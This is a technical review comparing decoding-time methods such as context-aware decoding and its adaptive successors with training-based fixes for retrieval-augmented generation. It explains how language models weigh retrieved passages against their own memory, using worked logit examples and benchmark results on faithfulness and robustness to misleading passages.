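# Decoding-time fixes and training-based fixes for retrieval-augmented generation: cost, robustness and when each helps

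## What goes wrong when a language model answers from retrieved text?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a retriever fetches passages from a collection of documents, and a language model, called the generator, answers a question with those passages in its prompt. The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis and Perez, 2020), which joined a pretrained text generator to a searchable index of Wikipedia and fine-tuned the result. RAG is useful because a model's parametric knowledge, meaning what it can answer from its weights alone, is limited to its training data, and adding documents to a collection costs far less than retraining a large model.

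Even with the right text in the prompt, a language model sometimes gives an outdated answer from its weights. It can also copy an error from a bad passage when it would have answered correctly without it. Engineers have two broad ways to fix these problems. They can change how the system picks each word of the answer, or retrain the model.

### One question, start to finish

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) illustrate the problem in *Trusting Your Evidence* with the question "How many World Cups has Argentina won?" Argentina's men won in 1978, 1986 and 2022. The answer is still three, because they lost the July 2026 final to Spain, according to PBS News' *PHOTOS* (2026).

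*Towards Understanding Systems Trade-offs in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Model Inference* (Shen, Umar and colleagues, 2024) describes a process that starts before anyone asks a question. The operator splits the documents into chunks, and an encoder model turns each chunk into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that are close together. When a question arrives, the system turns it into a vector too and looks for the nearest chunks. A reranker may reorder these by relevance. The system then puts the best few into the prompt, before the question.

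Shen and colleagues built a system that searched a store of 100 million chunks of 100 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one). The search returned 20 chunks, and the top two went into the prompt. Searches like this are approximate to save time. Recall, the share of the truly nearest chunks that the search finds, ranged from 0.61 to 0.87 across the three indexes they compared, so some bad passages will always reach the prompt.

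The generator then produces the answer one token at a time. For every token in its vocabulary it computes a score, the logit, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(token) = exp(logit of that token) / sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

The system picks the most probable token, or draws one at random according to the probabilities, then appends it to the text and repeats. The passage and the training data both affect the same scores, which don't show which of the two made a given token more likely. When they favor different tokens, the one with stronger support gets the higher probability. Shi and colleagues gave LLaMA, an early open model from Meta, a passage listing the three years Argentina won the World Cup, and it still predicted "Two" when asked how many times Argentina had won.

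### Four kinds of passage

With no passage, the older of two hypothetical models answers "Two" and the newer one answers "Three". The table shows what each should do with four passages.

| Passage in the prompt | Answer from the weights alone | Correct behaviour | Effect of trusting the passage more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting: a list of wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022 | Three | Answer "Three" | Little or none |
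| Correcting: the same list, given to the older model | Two | Switch to "Three" | Better |
| Irrelevant: a match report on Spain's 2026 win, with no count of titles | Three | Disregard it and answer "Three" | None, or worse |
| False: an invented report that Argentina won in 2026, its fourth title | Three | Keep "Three" | Worse |

If the weights hold no answer either, the right response to an irrelevant passage is to decline.

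The supporting and correcting passages are word for word the same. Whether a passage supports or corrects depends on the number already in the model's weights, so nobody can sort passages into these kinds just by reading them. The correcting and false passages are also hard for the model to distinguish, because both give a number that differs from the one in its weights, in the same confident prose, and a model trained before July 2026 has no record of who won that final.

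Suppose the older model, with the correct list in its prompt, assigns hypothetical logits of 2.0 to "Two" and 1.6 to "Three", and all other tokens have negligible probability. "Two" then has a probability of about 60%. A crude repair that adds 1 to the logit of whichever token the passage favours raises "Three" to 2.6, which gives it a probability of about 65%, and the system now answers correctly. Now suppose the newer model, given the invented report, assigns logits of 2.0 to "Three" and 1.6 to "Four". The same repair raises the probability of "Four" to about 65%, so the system replaces a correct answer with a wrong one.

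Older models often failed to follow a retrieved passage that contradicted what they had learned in training. Shi and colleagues tested LLaMA-30B on NQ-Swap, a set of real search questions in which researchers had replaced the answer in each supporting document with another name. The model gave the document's answer only 9.6% of the time. Recent models have followed contradicting text far more often. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put one contradicting sentence before each of 450 factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%.

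Part of that gap comes from the tests. When a name is swapped inside a long document, other details still fit the original, whereas a single blunt sentence has no other details to conflict with the change. Earlier turns in the conversation also matter. When Jeripity Venkata had the models commit to their own answer first, Claude's rate fell to 85.1% and GPT-5.5's to 84.0%. Even so, when a current model is given a clear passage, its tendency to keep its own answer is no longer the obvious concern.

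Irrelevant passages also lower accuracy, especially distractors, which look relevant but do not contain the answer. In *The Distracting Effect*, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) measured how distracting a passage is by telling a model to decline if the passage held no answer, then computing the probability that it would answer anyway. When they placed a strongly distracting passage next to the correct one, accuracy fell by 6 to 11 points across the seven models tested. Larger size helped only partly, as the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3 still dropped from 81.1% to 75.2%.

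Current models are weakest at handling false passages. For *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) wrote a true, a false and an uninformative passage for each of 3,629 questions about news events. Their plainest prompt let the model use both the passage and its own knowledge, and told it to give the answer it believed correct if the two disagreed. GPT-5.1 still adopted the false answer 42.7% of the time on events that predate its training cutoff. The figure rose to 74.8% with a prompt that asked the model to check the passage but presented it as the primary source.

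That second prompt changes two things, so Lai and Huang also tested giving the passage priority without any checking, on 902 questions about more recent events. All five models tested this way adopted false answers more often, with OpenAI's o4-mini rising from 82.3% to 97.3%. This is the same effect as in the invented logit example, but in real systems and caused by an instruction.

Small models do no better. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), small Qwen, Phi and Llama models gave 2,350 answers from misleading passages. Of these, 59.6% repeated the planted answer, 4.3% were correct, and the rest were wrong in some other way. *When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the newest models still have this problem. Li, Liu and colleagues showed models a false scientific rule with several worked examples, then asked a question that the real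 rule should settle. Among responses that matched one of the two rules, GPT-5.6 Sol followed the real rule 55% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 14%. Worked examples probably influence models more than an ordinary retrieved passage does, so these percentages should not be read as error rates for RAG.

### Faithfulness and robustness

Researchers therefore pursue two separate goals. Faithfulness means giving the answer that the passage supports, whether or not that answer is true. Robustness means keeping a correct answer when the passage is irrelevant or misleading. The same answer meets both goals when the passage supports the correct answer, but the goals conflict when the passage is false. The faithful answer is then "Four", as the passage states, while the robust answer is "Three", which is correct.

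Whether a model should follow the retrieved text or give the true answer depends on the question. Someone who asks what a contract says wants its terms, however odd, while someone who asks a medical question wants the truth. Changing the prompt's wording can be enough to switch a model between the two. Jeripity Venkata found that models followed the contradicting sentence nearly always when told to answer only from the document, and between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model, when told to use their own knowledge.

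Published methods usually aim at one goal. *CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared seven techniques, two of them decoding methods, one designed for faithfulness and the other for robustness. A claim that a method "improves RAG" is hard to interpret without knowing which goal its test measured.

The tests themselves can hide this. To study how models handle passages that contradict what they learned in training, researchers need many such passages, and the easy way to make them is to edit true passages until they are false, or "counterfactual". *Accept or Repair* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from NQ-Swap in which the edited passage says that most of Ireland seceded from the United Kingdom in 1971. Asked when Ireland gained independence, Qwen3-8B answered 1922, and the test marked it wrong. That is fair as a measure of faithfulness to the passage, but the benchmark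 uses false passages to stand in for ones that would correct the model, so a method that scores well on it has also shown that it will override true answers. Lai and Huang keep the real-world answer as the reference throughout, so following a false passage earns a point on NQ-Swap but loses one on FutureBench.

### Scoring an answer

Two scores recur in this literature, exact match (EM) and F1, and both are used on the reading-comprehension questions that Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) published in *SQuAD*. *Stochastic Answer Networks for Machine Reading Comprehension* (2017) defines EM as the percentage of answers that match a reference answer exactly, and F1 as a measure of the average overlap between answers and reference answers.

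Suppose the reference is "three titles" and the system answers "three". Its exact match (EM) score is 0. Every word in the answer appears in the reference (precision 1), and half of the reference's words appear in the answer (recall 0.5), so F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5), or about 0.67. The answer "four titles" also gets an EM of 0, but its F1 is 0.5, which is high for a wrong answer. Some researchers loosen EM instead. Amiraz and colleagues, for example, accept any answer that contains the reference, so "George Washington" passes when the reference is "Washington".

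### Two families of repair

A decoding-time fix changes how the system chooses output tokens without changing the model's weights. Most of these fixes use contrastive decoding, which compares the logits from two prompts, usually one with the passage and one without it. Context-aware decoding (CAD), from Shi and colleagues, is the basic version for RAG.

A training-based fix changes the model's weights, typically by training it on many questions paired with good and bad passages. Afterward, the model can answer from a single prompt as usual.

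Training comes in three main forms. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce target answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely than the rejected one. Reinforcement learning has the model generate answers, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. One variant, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each answer's score with the average score of several answers sampled for the same question.

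An operator can also improve the retriever, add a reranker or reword the prompt, and comparisons of decoding-time and training-based fixes often include these measures as baselines. Better retrieval does not remove the need for a more robust generator. Amiraz and colleagues found that adding a reranker made the irrelevant passages near the top of the list more distracting on average. Their explanation is that passages that look relevant enough to mislead the reranker also mislead the model.

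### Prefill, decode and streams

Decoding-time and training-based fixes add computation at different stages. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026) divides the running of a model into two phases, prefill, when the model processes the prompt many tokens at a time, and decode, when it writes the answer one token per step.

Attention connects the phases by letting each token's computation draw on the tokens before it. During prefill, every attention layer stores a key vector and a value vector for each prompt token. These vectors form the key-value cache, so the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole prompt for each new token. Each decode step reads the entire cache and adds one entry per layer. Prefill therefore tends to be limited by computing power, and decode by how fast the hardware can read memory.

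The cache takes up a good deal of space. Its size in bytes is

2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × tokens × bytes per number

where the 2 covers keys and values. For a model built like the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head dimension of 128 and 2 bytes per number, that is 320 KiB for every token. A prompt of about 4,000 tokens, enough for a handful of long passages, needs 1.25 GiB.

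A stream is one copy of this running computation for one prompt, with its own cache. Ordinary RAG and retrained models use one stream per question, while contrastive decoding needs at least two. For the Argentina question, one stream prefills the passages and the question, and the other prefills only the question, which is perhaps a dozen tokens and takes under 4 MiB of cache. At each step, both streams produce logits for the next token, the decoding rule combines them, and the chosen token goes into both streams. Starting the second stream takes little compute, but it must run its own decode step for every token of the answer.

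## How do decoding-time fixes change the answer?

Many decoding-time fixes build on context-aware decoding (CAD), a contrastive rule from Shi and colleagues that favours tokens the passage made more likely.

### Deriving CAD

Let p(y) be the probability of token y when the prompt contains the question and the passage, and m(y) its probability when the prompt contains only the question, so the model must answer from memory. Both also depend on the answer tokens already generated.

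Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance. For a passage c and a token y it is

PMI = log [ P(c and y) / (P(c) × P(y)) ]

where every probability takes the question and the answer so far as given. P(c and y) equals P(c) × p(y), and P(y) is just m(y). P(c) therefore cancels, which leaves

PMI = log p(y) − log m(y)

A positive value means that the passage raised the token's probability. CAD adds alpha times this quantity to the token's ordinary log-probability:

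score(y) = log p(y) + alpha × PMI = (1 + alpha) × log p(y) − alpha × log m(y)

A log-probability is a logit minus a constant shared by the whole vocabulary. The constants drop out when the system turns scores back into probabilities, so CAD can use the logits directly:

score(y) = (1 + alpha) × with-passage logit − alpha × no-passage logit

Setting alpha to 0 gives ordinary decoding. If the passage has no effect on the next token, the PMI is zero and CAD changes nothing, however large alpha is. Shi and colleagues set alpha to 0.5 for summaries and 1 for tests where the passage contradicts the model's memory. They note that image generators use the same formula to follow a control input, such as a text description, more closely.

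The 2023 CAD results are now mostly of historical interest. On NQ-Swap, the benchmark with replaced names, CAD raised LLaMA-30B's score from 9.6% to 37.7%. On the unedited questions, it raised the score from 23.8% to 34.0%. CAD helped the models that read passages badly, but slightly hurt two FLAN-T5 models that already read them well, which lost 1.5 and 3.0 points on the unedited questions. Those two had trained on that dataset and scored above 80% without CAD, while every other model scored below 32%.

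### One answer changed, one answer lost

In the first example, the NQ-Swap passage dates Irish independence to 1971, but the model answers 1922 without the passage. The second example is a hypothetical question about how many floors a tower has. The passage gives the correct number, 111, which the model also answers without it, and mentions the tower's two basements. All the logits below are invented, and other tokens have negligible probability.

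| Question and alpha | Token | With-passage logit | No-passage logit | CAD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland, 0.5 | "1971" | 2.0 | −1.0 | 1.5 × 2.0 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 3.5 |
| Ireland, 0.5 | "1922" | 2.3 | 3.0 | 1.5 × 2.3 − 0.5 × 3.0 = 1.95 |
| Tower, 1 | "111" | 3.0 | 3.5 | 2 × 3.0 − 3.5 = 2.5 |
| Tower, 1 | "two" | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2 × 2.0 − 0.5 = 3.5 |

On the Ireland question, ordinary decoding with the passage gives "1971" a probability of about 0.43, so the system answers "1922". CAD raises the probability of "1971" to about 0.82, so the system answers "1971", which is faithful to the passage but false.

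On the tower question, ordinary decoding answers "111" with a probability of about 0.73. CAD cuts that to 0.27, and the system answers "two". The passage and the model's memory both supported "111", but CAD favors tokens whose probability rises when the passage is added. A token that is nearly certain without the passage has little room to rise, while a stray word from the passage starts low and can rise much further.

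The breaking point is easy to find. The lead of "111" over "two" is 1 with the passage and 3 without it, so CAD's lead is

(1 + alpha) × 1 − alpha × 3 = 1 − 2 × alpha

which reaches zero at an alpha of 0.5. Any stronger setting loses the answer. On the Ireland question, by contrast, CAD needs an alpha of only about 0.08 to change the answer.

In *AdaCAD*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024) found the same failure in real models. They took 500 questions, asked Llama-3-70B for its own answer to each, and wrote that answer into the passage so that passage and memory agreed. Ordinary decoding gave the passage's answer 88.2% of the time, while CAD, with alpha at 1, gave it only 64.0% of the time. They also compared the order of the 20 likeliest tokens before and after CAD. The rank correlation was 0.56 when passage and memory conflicted and 0.57 when they agreed, so CAD reordered the candidates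 about as much when there was no conflict to correct. In one case, a model using CAD was asked how many steps the CN Tower has and produced a sentence about a man who climbed it in 7 minutes and 52 seconds.

The marker that ends an answer is also a token, so CAD can change an answer's length. In *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) show that Qwen2.5-7B stopped early under a strong contrast, cutting "Alexander Fleming" to "Alexander". Llama3-8B instead kept copying from the passage after giving the answer.

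### A common scale

Jiang and colleagues put CAD and several of its successors into one formula:

score(y) = (1 − tau) × log m(y) + tau × log p(y)

At a tau of 0, the model answers from memory, and at 1 it decodes normally with the passage in the prompt. Values in between mix the two. Above 1, the weight on memory is negative, which pushes the output further from the memory-based answer than normal decoding with the passage does. CAD uses a tau of 1 + alpha.

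When tau is between 0 and 1, a token's lead over a rival always falls between its lead from memory and its lead with the passage. A token that leads in both cases therefore leads in every mixture. This rules out the tower failure when "111" leads in both, but it also means no mixture will produce "1971" when "1922" leads in both. A tau above 1 can change that answer, but it can also cause the tower failure.

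Jiang and colleagues tested the scale on questions sorted by what each model already knew. When Llama3-8B's memory was wrong and the passage was right, exact match rose from 2% at a tau of 0 to 71% at a tau of 0.75. When the memory was right and the passage was wrong, exact match fell from 92% to 18% over the same range and stayed at 0.75% for tau above 1.25. No fixed tau does well in both cases, so the later rules adjust it during decoding. These rules differ in what their designers assumed about the passage.

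### Rules that treat the passage as correct

Wang and colleagues kept CAD's formula and replaced the fixed alpha with a measure of how far the two distributions disagree. Their method, AdaCAD, uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). With a(y) as the average of p(y) and m(y), it is

JSD = ½ × sum of p(y) × log2 [p(y) / a(y)] + ½ × sum of m(y) × log2 [m(y) / a(y)]

where both sums run over the vocabulary. The result is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they share no tokens. AdaCAD recomputes it at every step and uses it as alpha.

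In the invented examples, the divergence is about 0.21 for Ireland, above the 0.08 required for a faithful answer, and about 0.07 for the tower, well below the 0.5 that makes the answer unfaithful. AdaCAD therefore gives the faithful answer both times, "1971" and "111".

The method is a compromise between CAD and ordinary decoding. On questions where passage and memory agreed, it scored 86.4%, close to ordinary decoding's 88.2%. On a matching set from NQ-Swap, it scored 62.8%, against 51.6% for ordinary decoding and 79.6% for CAD, which is less than half of CAD's gain. For long answers, Wang and colleagues had to add a floor of 0.3 to alpha, because the opening words of a summary are generic and the two distributions hardly differ there.

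COIECD, from Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint*, looks for conflict token by token. Its signal comes from entropy, the average surprise of a distribution, where a token's surprise is minus the log of its probability:

H(m) = −sum of m(y) × log m(y)

The idea is that in text a model would naturally write, each token's surprise stays near the entropy. A passage that agrees with the model's memory should keep to that band, so tokens outside it suggest a conflict. COIECD computes −log p(y) − H(m) for each token, turns the results into a distribution with the same formula that converts logits, and sets a lower and an upper bound. Then it scores the tokens in two ways:

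- within the bounds (no conflict): log m(y) + alpha × PMI
- outside the bounds (conflict): log p(y) + alpha × PMI

Yuan and colleagues set alpha to 1. The first line then reduces to log p(y), which is ordinary decoding, and the second is CAD at full strength.

COIECD's test depends only on the with-passage probabilities, because H(m) is one number for the whole vocabulary and cancels when COIECD turns the values into a distribution. With the published settings, the lower bound applies when at least two tokens have more than a quarter of the top token's probability, and those tokens get the CAD score. If only the top token passes that threshold, COIECD decodes as usual. The upper bound affects only the least likely tokens.

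An ablation by Yuan and colleagues fits this reading. On Natural Questions (NQ), the set of real search questions used to build NQ-Swap, removing the upper bound lowered LLaMA2-13B's exact match from 46.2% to 46.1%. Removing the lower bound lowered it to 44.1%, close to the 43.8% of ordinary decoding.

In effect, COIECD uses CAD when the leading candidates are close after the model has read the passage, which protects confident answers. LLaMA2-13B scored 73.1% with ordinary decoding, 67.5% with CAD and 72.4% with COIECD where passage and memory agreed. But close candidates don't always mean there is a conflict. In the tower example, "111" is less than three times as likely as "two", so COIECD applies CAD and gets the answer wrong.

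Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding*, use a small classifier to predict, once for each question, whether the context conflicts with the model's memory. The classifier bases its prediction on the model's attention weights. If it predicts no conflict, the system decodes normally. Otherwise, the system applies a contrast of varying strength. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, CAD cut Llama3-8B's accuracy from 88.6% to 55.8%, while this method kept it at 88.0%.

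All of these methods vary how hard the system pushes towards the passage, and none pulls back towards memory.

### Rules that can fall back on memory

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Contrastive Decoding in Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Handling Noisy Contexts*, start from the possibility that the retriever has fetched the wrong text. Their rule, ACD, begins with the no-passage logits and adds a share of the change that the passage made:

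score(y) = no-passage logit + w × (with-passage logit − no-passage logit)

w = H(m) / (H(m) + H(p))

If the passage makes the model's prediction more certain, H(p) is small and w, the weight on the passage, approaches 1. If the prediction was confident without the passage but becomes uncertain with it, w approaches 0 and the answer comes from the model's memory. If the two entropies are equal, the passage and the model's memory each get half the weight.

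On the Ireland question, the model is nearly certain from memory (0.13 bits of entropy) and almost evenly split after reading the passage (0.98 bits). That makes w about 0.12, so ACD keeps "1922". On the tower question, w is about 0.25, and ACD keeps "111".

In ACD, w takes the place of tau and never exceeds 1, so ACD cannot give the retrieved text more influence than ordinary decoding does. It could not have helped the LLaMA model that answered "Two" with the full list of Argentina's wins in its prompt, because that model preferred "Two" with and without the list. ACD's gains come when the retrieved passage lacks the answer. With Llama3-8B on NQ and a single retrieved passage, ACD raised exact match from 14.4% to 18.7% in those cases, but lowered it from 63.1% to 62.0% when the passage contained the answer.

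Kim and colleagues also checked whether w is lower for bad passages. They compared cases where the model could answer the question alone but was given a bad passage with cases where it could not answer alone but was given a good one. On NQ, a randomly chosen good-passage case had a higher w at the first token than a randomly chosen bad-passage case about 73% of the time, where chance is 50%. However, a model that knows an answer tends to have a low H(m), which lowers w whatever the passage says, so part of the 73% may reflect what the model knew rather than the quality of the passage.

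A different approach changes what the system subtracts. Zhao, Monti and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models through Contrastive Decoding*, add a third prompt containing an irrelevant passage:

score(y) = no-passage logit + alpha × (relevant-passage logit − irrelevant-passage logit)

In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the relevant passage supports "Nanjing", but the model learned "Taipei" in training. With an irrelevant passage the model still favours "Taipei", so the subtraction lowers "Taipei" and raises "Nanjing". The irrelevant text can be a low-ranked search result, a random passage or something written to mislead, and Zhao and colleagues found that even using the same passage for every question works.

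When alpha is 1 and the irrelevant passage leaves the logits as they were with no passage, the formula's first and last terms cancel. This leaves only the relevant-passage logits, as in ordinary decoding. So when alpha is 1, any difference from ordinary decoding comes from the irrelevant passage's effect on the model, such as drawing out an answer it would give to almost any text.

Zhao and colleagues also tried setting alpha from the model's confidence, measured as the probability of its top token. If confidence is higher without the passage, alpha is 1 minus that confidence. Otherwise, alpha is the confidence with the passage. For example, if confidence is 98% without the passage and lower with it, alpha is 0.02 and the passage has almost no effect.

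Whether the confidence rule helps depends on how accurate the model's memory is. Llama-2-70B answered 79.7% of TriviaQA questions correctly with no passage, and on that dataset the confidence rule scored 81.7%, compared with 78.4% for a fixed alpha of 1. On NQ, where the model answered only 37.9% correctly with no passage, the fixed alpha scored higher, at 58.9% compared with 55.2%.

CK-PLUG, from *Parameters vs. Context* (2025), gives the operator a dial. It first computes the confidence gain, H(m) − H(p), at each step. A positive value means that the passage made the model more certain, and CK-PLUG leaves that token alone. When the value is negative, CK-PLUG treats the token as a conflict and rescores the leading candidates from both sources:

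score(y) = alpha × log m(y) + (1 − alpha) × [log p(y) − log m(y)]

Here a higher alpha gives more weight to memory, the reverse of CAD. At 1, the answer comes from memory alone. At 0, only the PMI counts, which is a stronger contrast than any CAD setting. At 0.5, the two log m(y) terms cancel, so tokens rank exactly as they would in ordinary decoding. An operator can lower alpha for a carefully edited collection and raise it when searching the open web.

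CK-PLUG can also set alpha automatically, as H(p) / (H(m) + H(p)). Substituting this into the score and rescaling gives a tau of H(m) / H(p). CK-PLUG only adjusts the output when H(m) is smaller than H(p), so tau is always below 1. The automatic mode can therefore move an answer towards memory but never further towards the passage.

Jiang and colleagues' own rule, adaptive regime routing (ARR), can set tau above or below 1. It compares the top token's probability with and without the passage. If the passage raised that probability, tau is 1 plus the JSD, as in AdaCAD, and otherwise it is 1 minus the JSD. Jiang and colleagues also tried simpler tests for choosing between the two, but checking only whether the passage changed the top token was barely better than chance at separating correct passages from false ones.

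ARR raised Llama3-8B's exact match on false passages from 4.5% to 33.3%. Two thirds of the answers were still wrong, even though the model could answer every question in that set correctly on its own. A model's confidence is an imperfect guide to correctness because a clearly written false passage can also raise it.

The next table applies the rules to the two invented examples. For the irrelevant-passage rule, we use the confidence-based alpha and assume that the irrelevant text leaves the no-passage logits unchanged.

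| Rule | Ireland answer (probability) | Tower answer (probability) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | "1922" (0.57) | "111" (0.73) |
| CAD, alpha 1 | "1971" (0.97) | "two" (0.73) |
| AdaCAD | "1971" (0.61) | "111" (0.70) |
| COIECD | "1971" (0.97) | "two" (0.73) |
| ACD | "1922" (0.97) | "111" (0.92) |
| Irrelevant-passage contrast | "1922" (0.98) | "111" (0.95) |
| CK-PLUG, automatic | "1922" (0.96) | "111" (0.85) |
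| ARR | "1922" (0.74) | "111" (0.76) |

The last four rules give the true date for Ireland, but only because the model's memory was right. If the memory were outdated and the logits were the same, these four rules would keep the wrong answer, while CAD, AdaCAD and COIECD would correct it.

A method's code can also differ from its published formula. Jiang and colleagues found that CoCoA, another adaptive rule, has a tau between 0 and 1 in its published formula, which would put it with the rules that let the model fall back on memory. But the default settings in its public code give a tau of 1.5, which is CAD with an alpha of 0.5.

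Chat models create a further problem for comparing streams. Kim and colleagues, who tested only base models, note that a chat model may open with "According to the given context" when it has a passage but answer directly when it does not. The difference between the two streams' logits at the first step then reflects phrasing as well as facts.

### Methods that need only one stream

Some decoding-time fixes avoid the second prompt by using the model's intermediate results from the first. A language model is a stack of layers, and each passes its result to the next. Normally only the last layer's output is converted to logits, but the same conversion also works on the output of earlier layers.

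In *LFD*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025) looked for the layers that a passage influences most. They deleted the text containing the answer from the passage and measured how much each layer of Llama2-7B changed. The change was small in the first 14 of the 32 layers, grew from layer 15 to layer 26, and shrank in the last six. They conclude that the middle layers use information from the passage and the final ones rely on the model's memory. In their illustration, the middle layers favour "Real Madrid", which the documents support, and the final layers change the answer to "Barcelona".

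Their method, layer-fused decoding (LFD), brings the earlier signal back. Each layer contains a feed-forward network, a component that other researchers have linked to stored facts. LFD converts this network's input and output into token probabilities and takes the JSD between them as a sign of how much memory the layer added. It picks the layer with the lowest value in the second half of the stack, then adds that layer's log-probabilities to the final layer's:

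score(y) = log-probability at the chosen layer + log-probability at the final layer

A filter removes tokens that score too low at the chosen layer, since early predictions are noisy.

The gains from LFD vary between models. On 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, DeepSeek-7B rose from 26.1% to 42.9%. The newer Qwen3-8B rose only from 62.5% to 63.0%, and choosing the layer at random gave 62.9%. Sun and colleagues included a passage with the answer in every prompt, so their tests show whether LFD helps a model use good text. They don't show what happens when the final layers would have corrected a false passage.

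Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding for Mitigating Context Faithfulness Hallucinations*, use attention instead. They found that when a model got the first token of an answer wrong, the right token ranked between second and fourth in 43% of cases. In these cases, the model had identified the right word in the passage but given it too little weight.

Their method, DAGCD, starts with a small classifier that predicts from attention weights which passage tokens the model is using. Training it takes only 100 examples and leaves the language model's own weights alone. At each step, DAGCD gives the passage tokens that the classifier picks out a usage score, u(y), which adds up to 1 across them. It then raises the probability of any that are already among the model's top ten candidates:

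new score(y) = p(y) + alpha × H × u(y)

H is the entropy of p, scaled between 0 and 1, so the adjustment is small when the model is confident. Huang and colleagues set alpha to 2 for base models and 4 for chat models.

On the Ireland question, if H is 0.3 and "1971" has a usage score of 0.8, the score for "1971" rises from 0.43 to 0.43 + 2 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.91. "1922" does not appear in the edited passage, so its score stays at 0.57 and the answer changes from "1922" to "1971".

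Huang and colleagues report that DAGCD improves exact match by a relative average of 17.67% for base models but only 2.25% for chat models, which are less uncertain to begin with. DAGCD is one of the rules that treat the passage as correct, since it can only add probability to words from the passage. Every test passage contained the answer that the benchmark counted as correct, and Huang and colleagues list misleading passages as an open problem.

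## What do decoding-time fixes gain, and what do they break?

Contrastive decoding helps most when the passage contradicts the model's memory and does the most harm when the two agree. *Accept or Repair*, the October 2026 study that was the source of the Irish independence example, measured both effects. Lee and colleagues tested eight existing methods and one of their own on six models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Llama and Mistral families.

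The evaluation used two groups of passages. The counterfactual group combines NQ-Swap with FaithEval, a multiple-choice test whose passages support a false option. The ordinary group contains the unedited NQ-Swap passages, SQuAD, and HotpotQA, which mixes two useful paragraphs with up to eight distractors. In both groups, the correct answer is the one the passage supports, so higher scores on the counterfactual group mean the models are more faithful to the passage. With plain sampling and no fix, the models averaged 60.3 points on the counterfactual group and 74.7 on the ordinary one.

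Four of the eight methods compare logits with and without the passage: CAD, AdaCAD, COIECD and No-Worse CAD (Tao and Agrawal, 2026, *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*). Two more keep CAD's formula but subtract the logits of a different prompt. Random-passage contrast uses a passage from another question, and Instructive Decoding uses an instruction to ignore the passage. The last two use a strict prompt, an instruction to answer only from the passage even if it contradicts what the model learned in training. Lee and colleagues ran that prompt alone and with CAD.

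| Method | Change on counterfactual passages (points) | Change on ordinary passages (points) | Wrong counterfactual answers fixed | Correct ordinary answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAD | +7.8 | −2.1 | 22.0% | 12.2% |
| COIECD | +7.7 | −1.9 | 21.6% | 11.9% |
| AdaCAD | +3.2 | +0.1 | 9.4% | 3.9% |
| No-Worse CAD | +0.3 | +0.1 | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| Random-passage contrast | +5.8 | −0.3 | 17.6% | 9.7% |
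| Instructive Decoding | +5.8 | 0.0 | 19.2% | 8.7% |
| Strict prompt | +2.2 | 0.0 | 9.3% | 3.7% |
| Strict prompt with CAD | +9.6 | −3.6 | 28.0% | 15.8% |
| Accept-or-Repair | +12.5 | +2.3 | 31.2% | 0.0% |

Among the eight existing methods, those that fix the most answers also break the most. Random sampling changes some answers by chance, but a second plain sample broke only 2.7% of the correct ordinary answers. On counterfactual passages, the strict prompt gained about two thirds as much as AdaCAD, without a second stream.

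On ordinary passages, CAD breaks 12.2% of correct answers, but its F1 score falls by only 2.1 points. This is partly because CAD also improves some wrong answers, and partly because F1 is more lenient than the exact match used to count broken answers. When Lee and colleagues had two language models judge whether answers meant the same thing as the reference, CAD broke 7.8% of the correct ones according to one model and 5.9% according to the other.

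### How CAD loses a correct answer

CAD can replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Asked how many games in a row the University of Connecticut women's basketball team had won, Qwen3-8B correctly answered 111 without CAD. The passage also mentioned the team's "two longest winning streaks", and with CAD the model answered "two".

The tower example suggests that CAD does more damage when the model could already answer correctly without the passage, and Lee and colleagues found this pattern. They grouped answers that appeared in an ordinary passage by how probable each was without it. CAD lowered F1 by 3.0 points where that probability was below 1%, and by 7.4 points where it was at least 50%. AdaCAD, which weakens the contrast when the two distributions agree, lowered F1 by 0.7 to 1.3 points in every group.

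CAD changed 18.5% of the answers that appeared in the passage, and 41% of those changes produced an answer that the passage did not contain, even though the method is meant to make models more faithful to their context.

### How much depends on alpha

The size of the trade-off depends heavily on alpha. Lee and colleagues tried four values for CAD:

| Alpha | Counterfactual passages | Ordinary passages |
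|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | +3.7 | +0.2 |
| 0.5 | +5.9 | −0.1 |
| 1 | +7.8 | −2.1 |
| 2 | +8.0 | −7.7 |

Raising alpha from 1 to 2 adds almost nothing on counterfactual passages and lowers the score on ordinary ones by another 5.6 points. An alpha of 0.5 keeps three quarters of the gain with almost no loss on ordinary passages. On the development questions, the average gain was 2.67 points with 0.5 and 2.66 with 1. Lee and colleagues chose 1 because their rule favoured the original paper's setting when scores were that close. If they had chosen 0.5, CAD would have shown almost no loss on ordinary passages in the main comparison.

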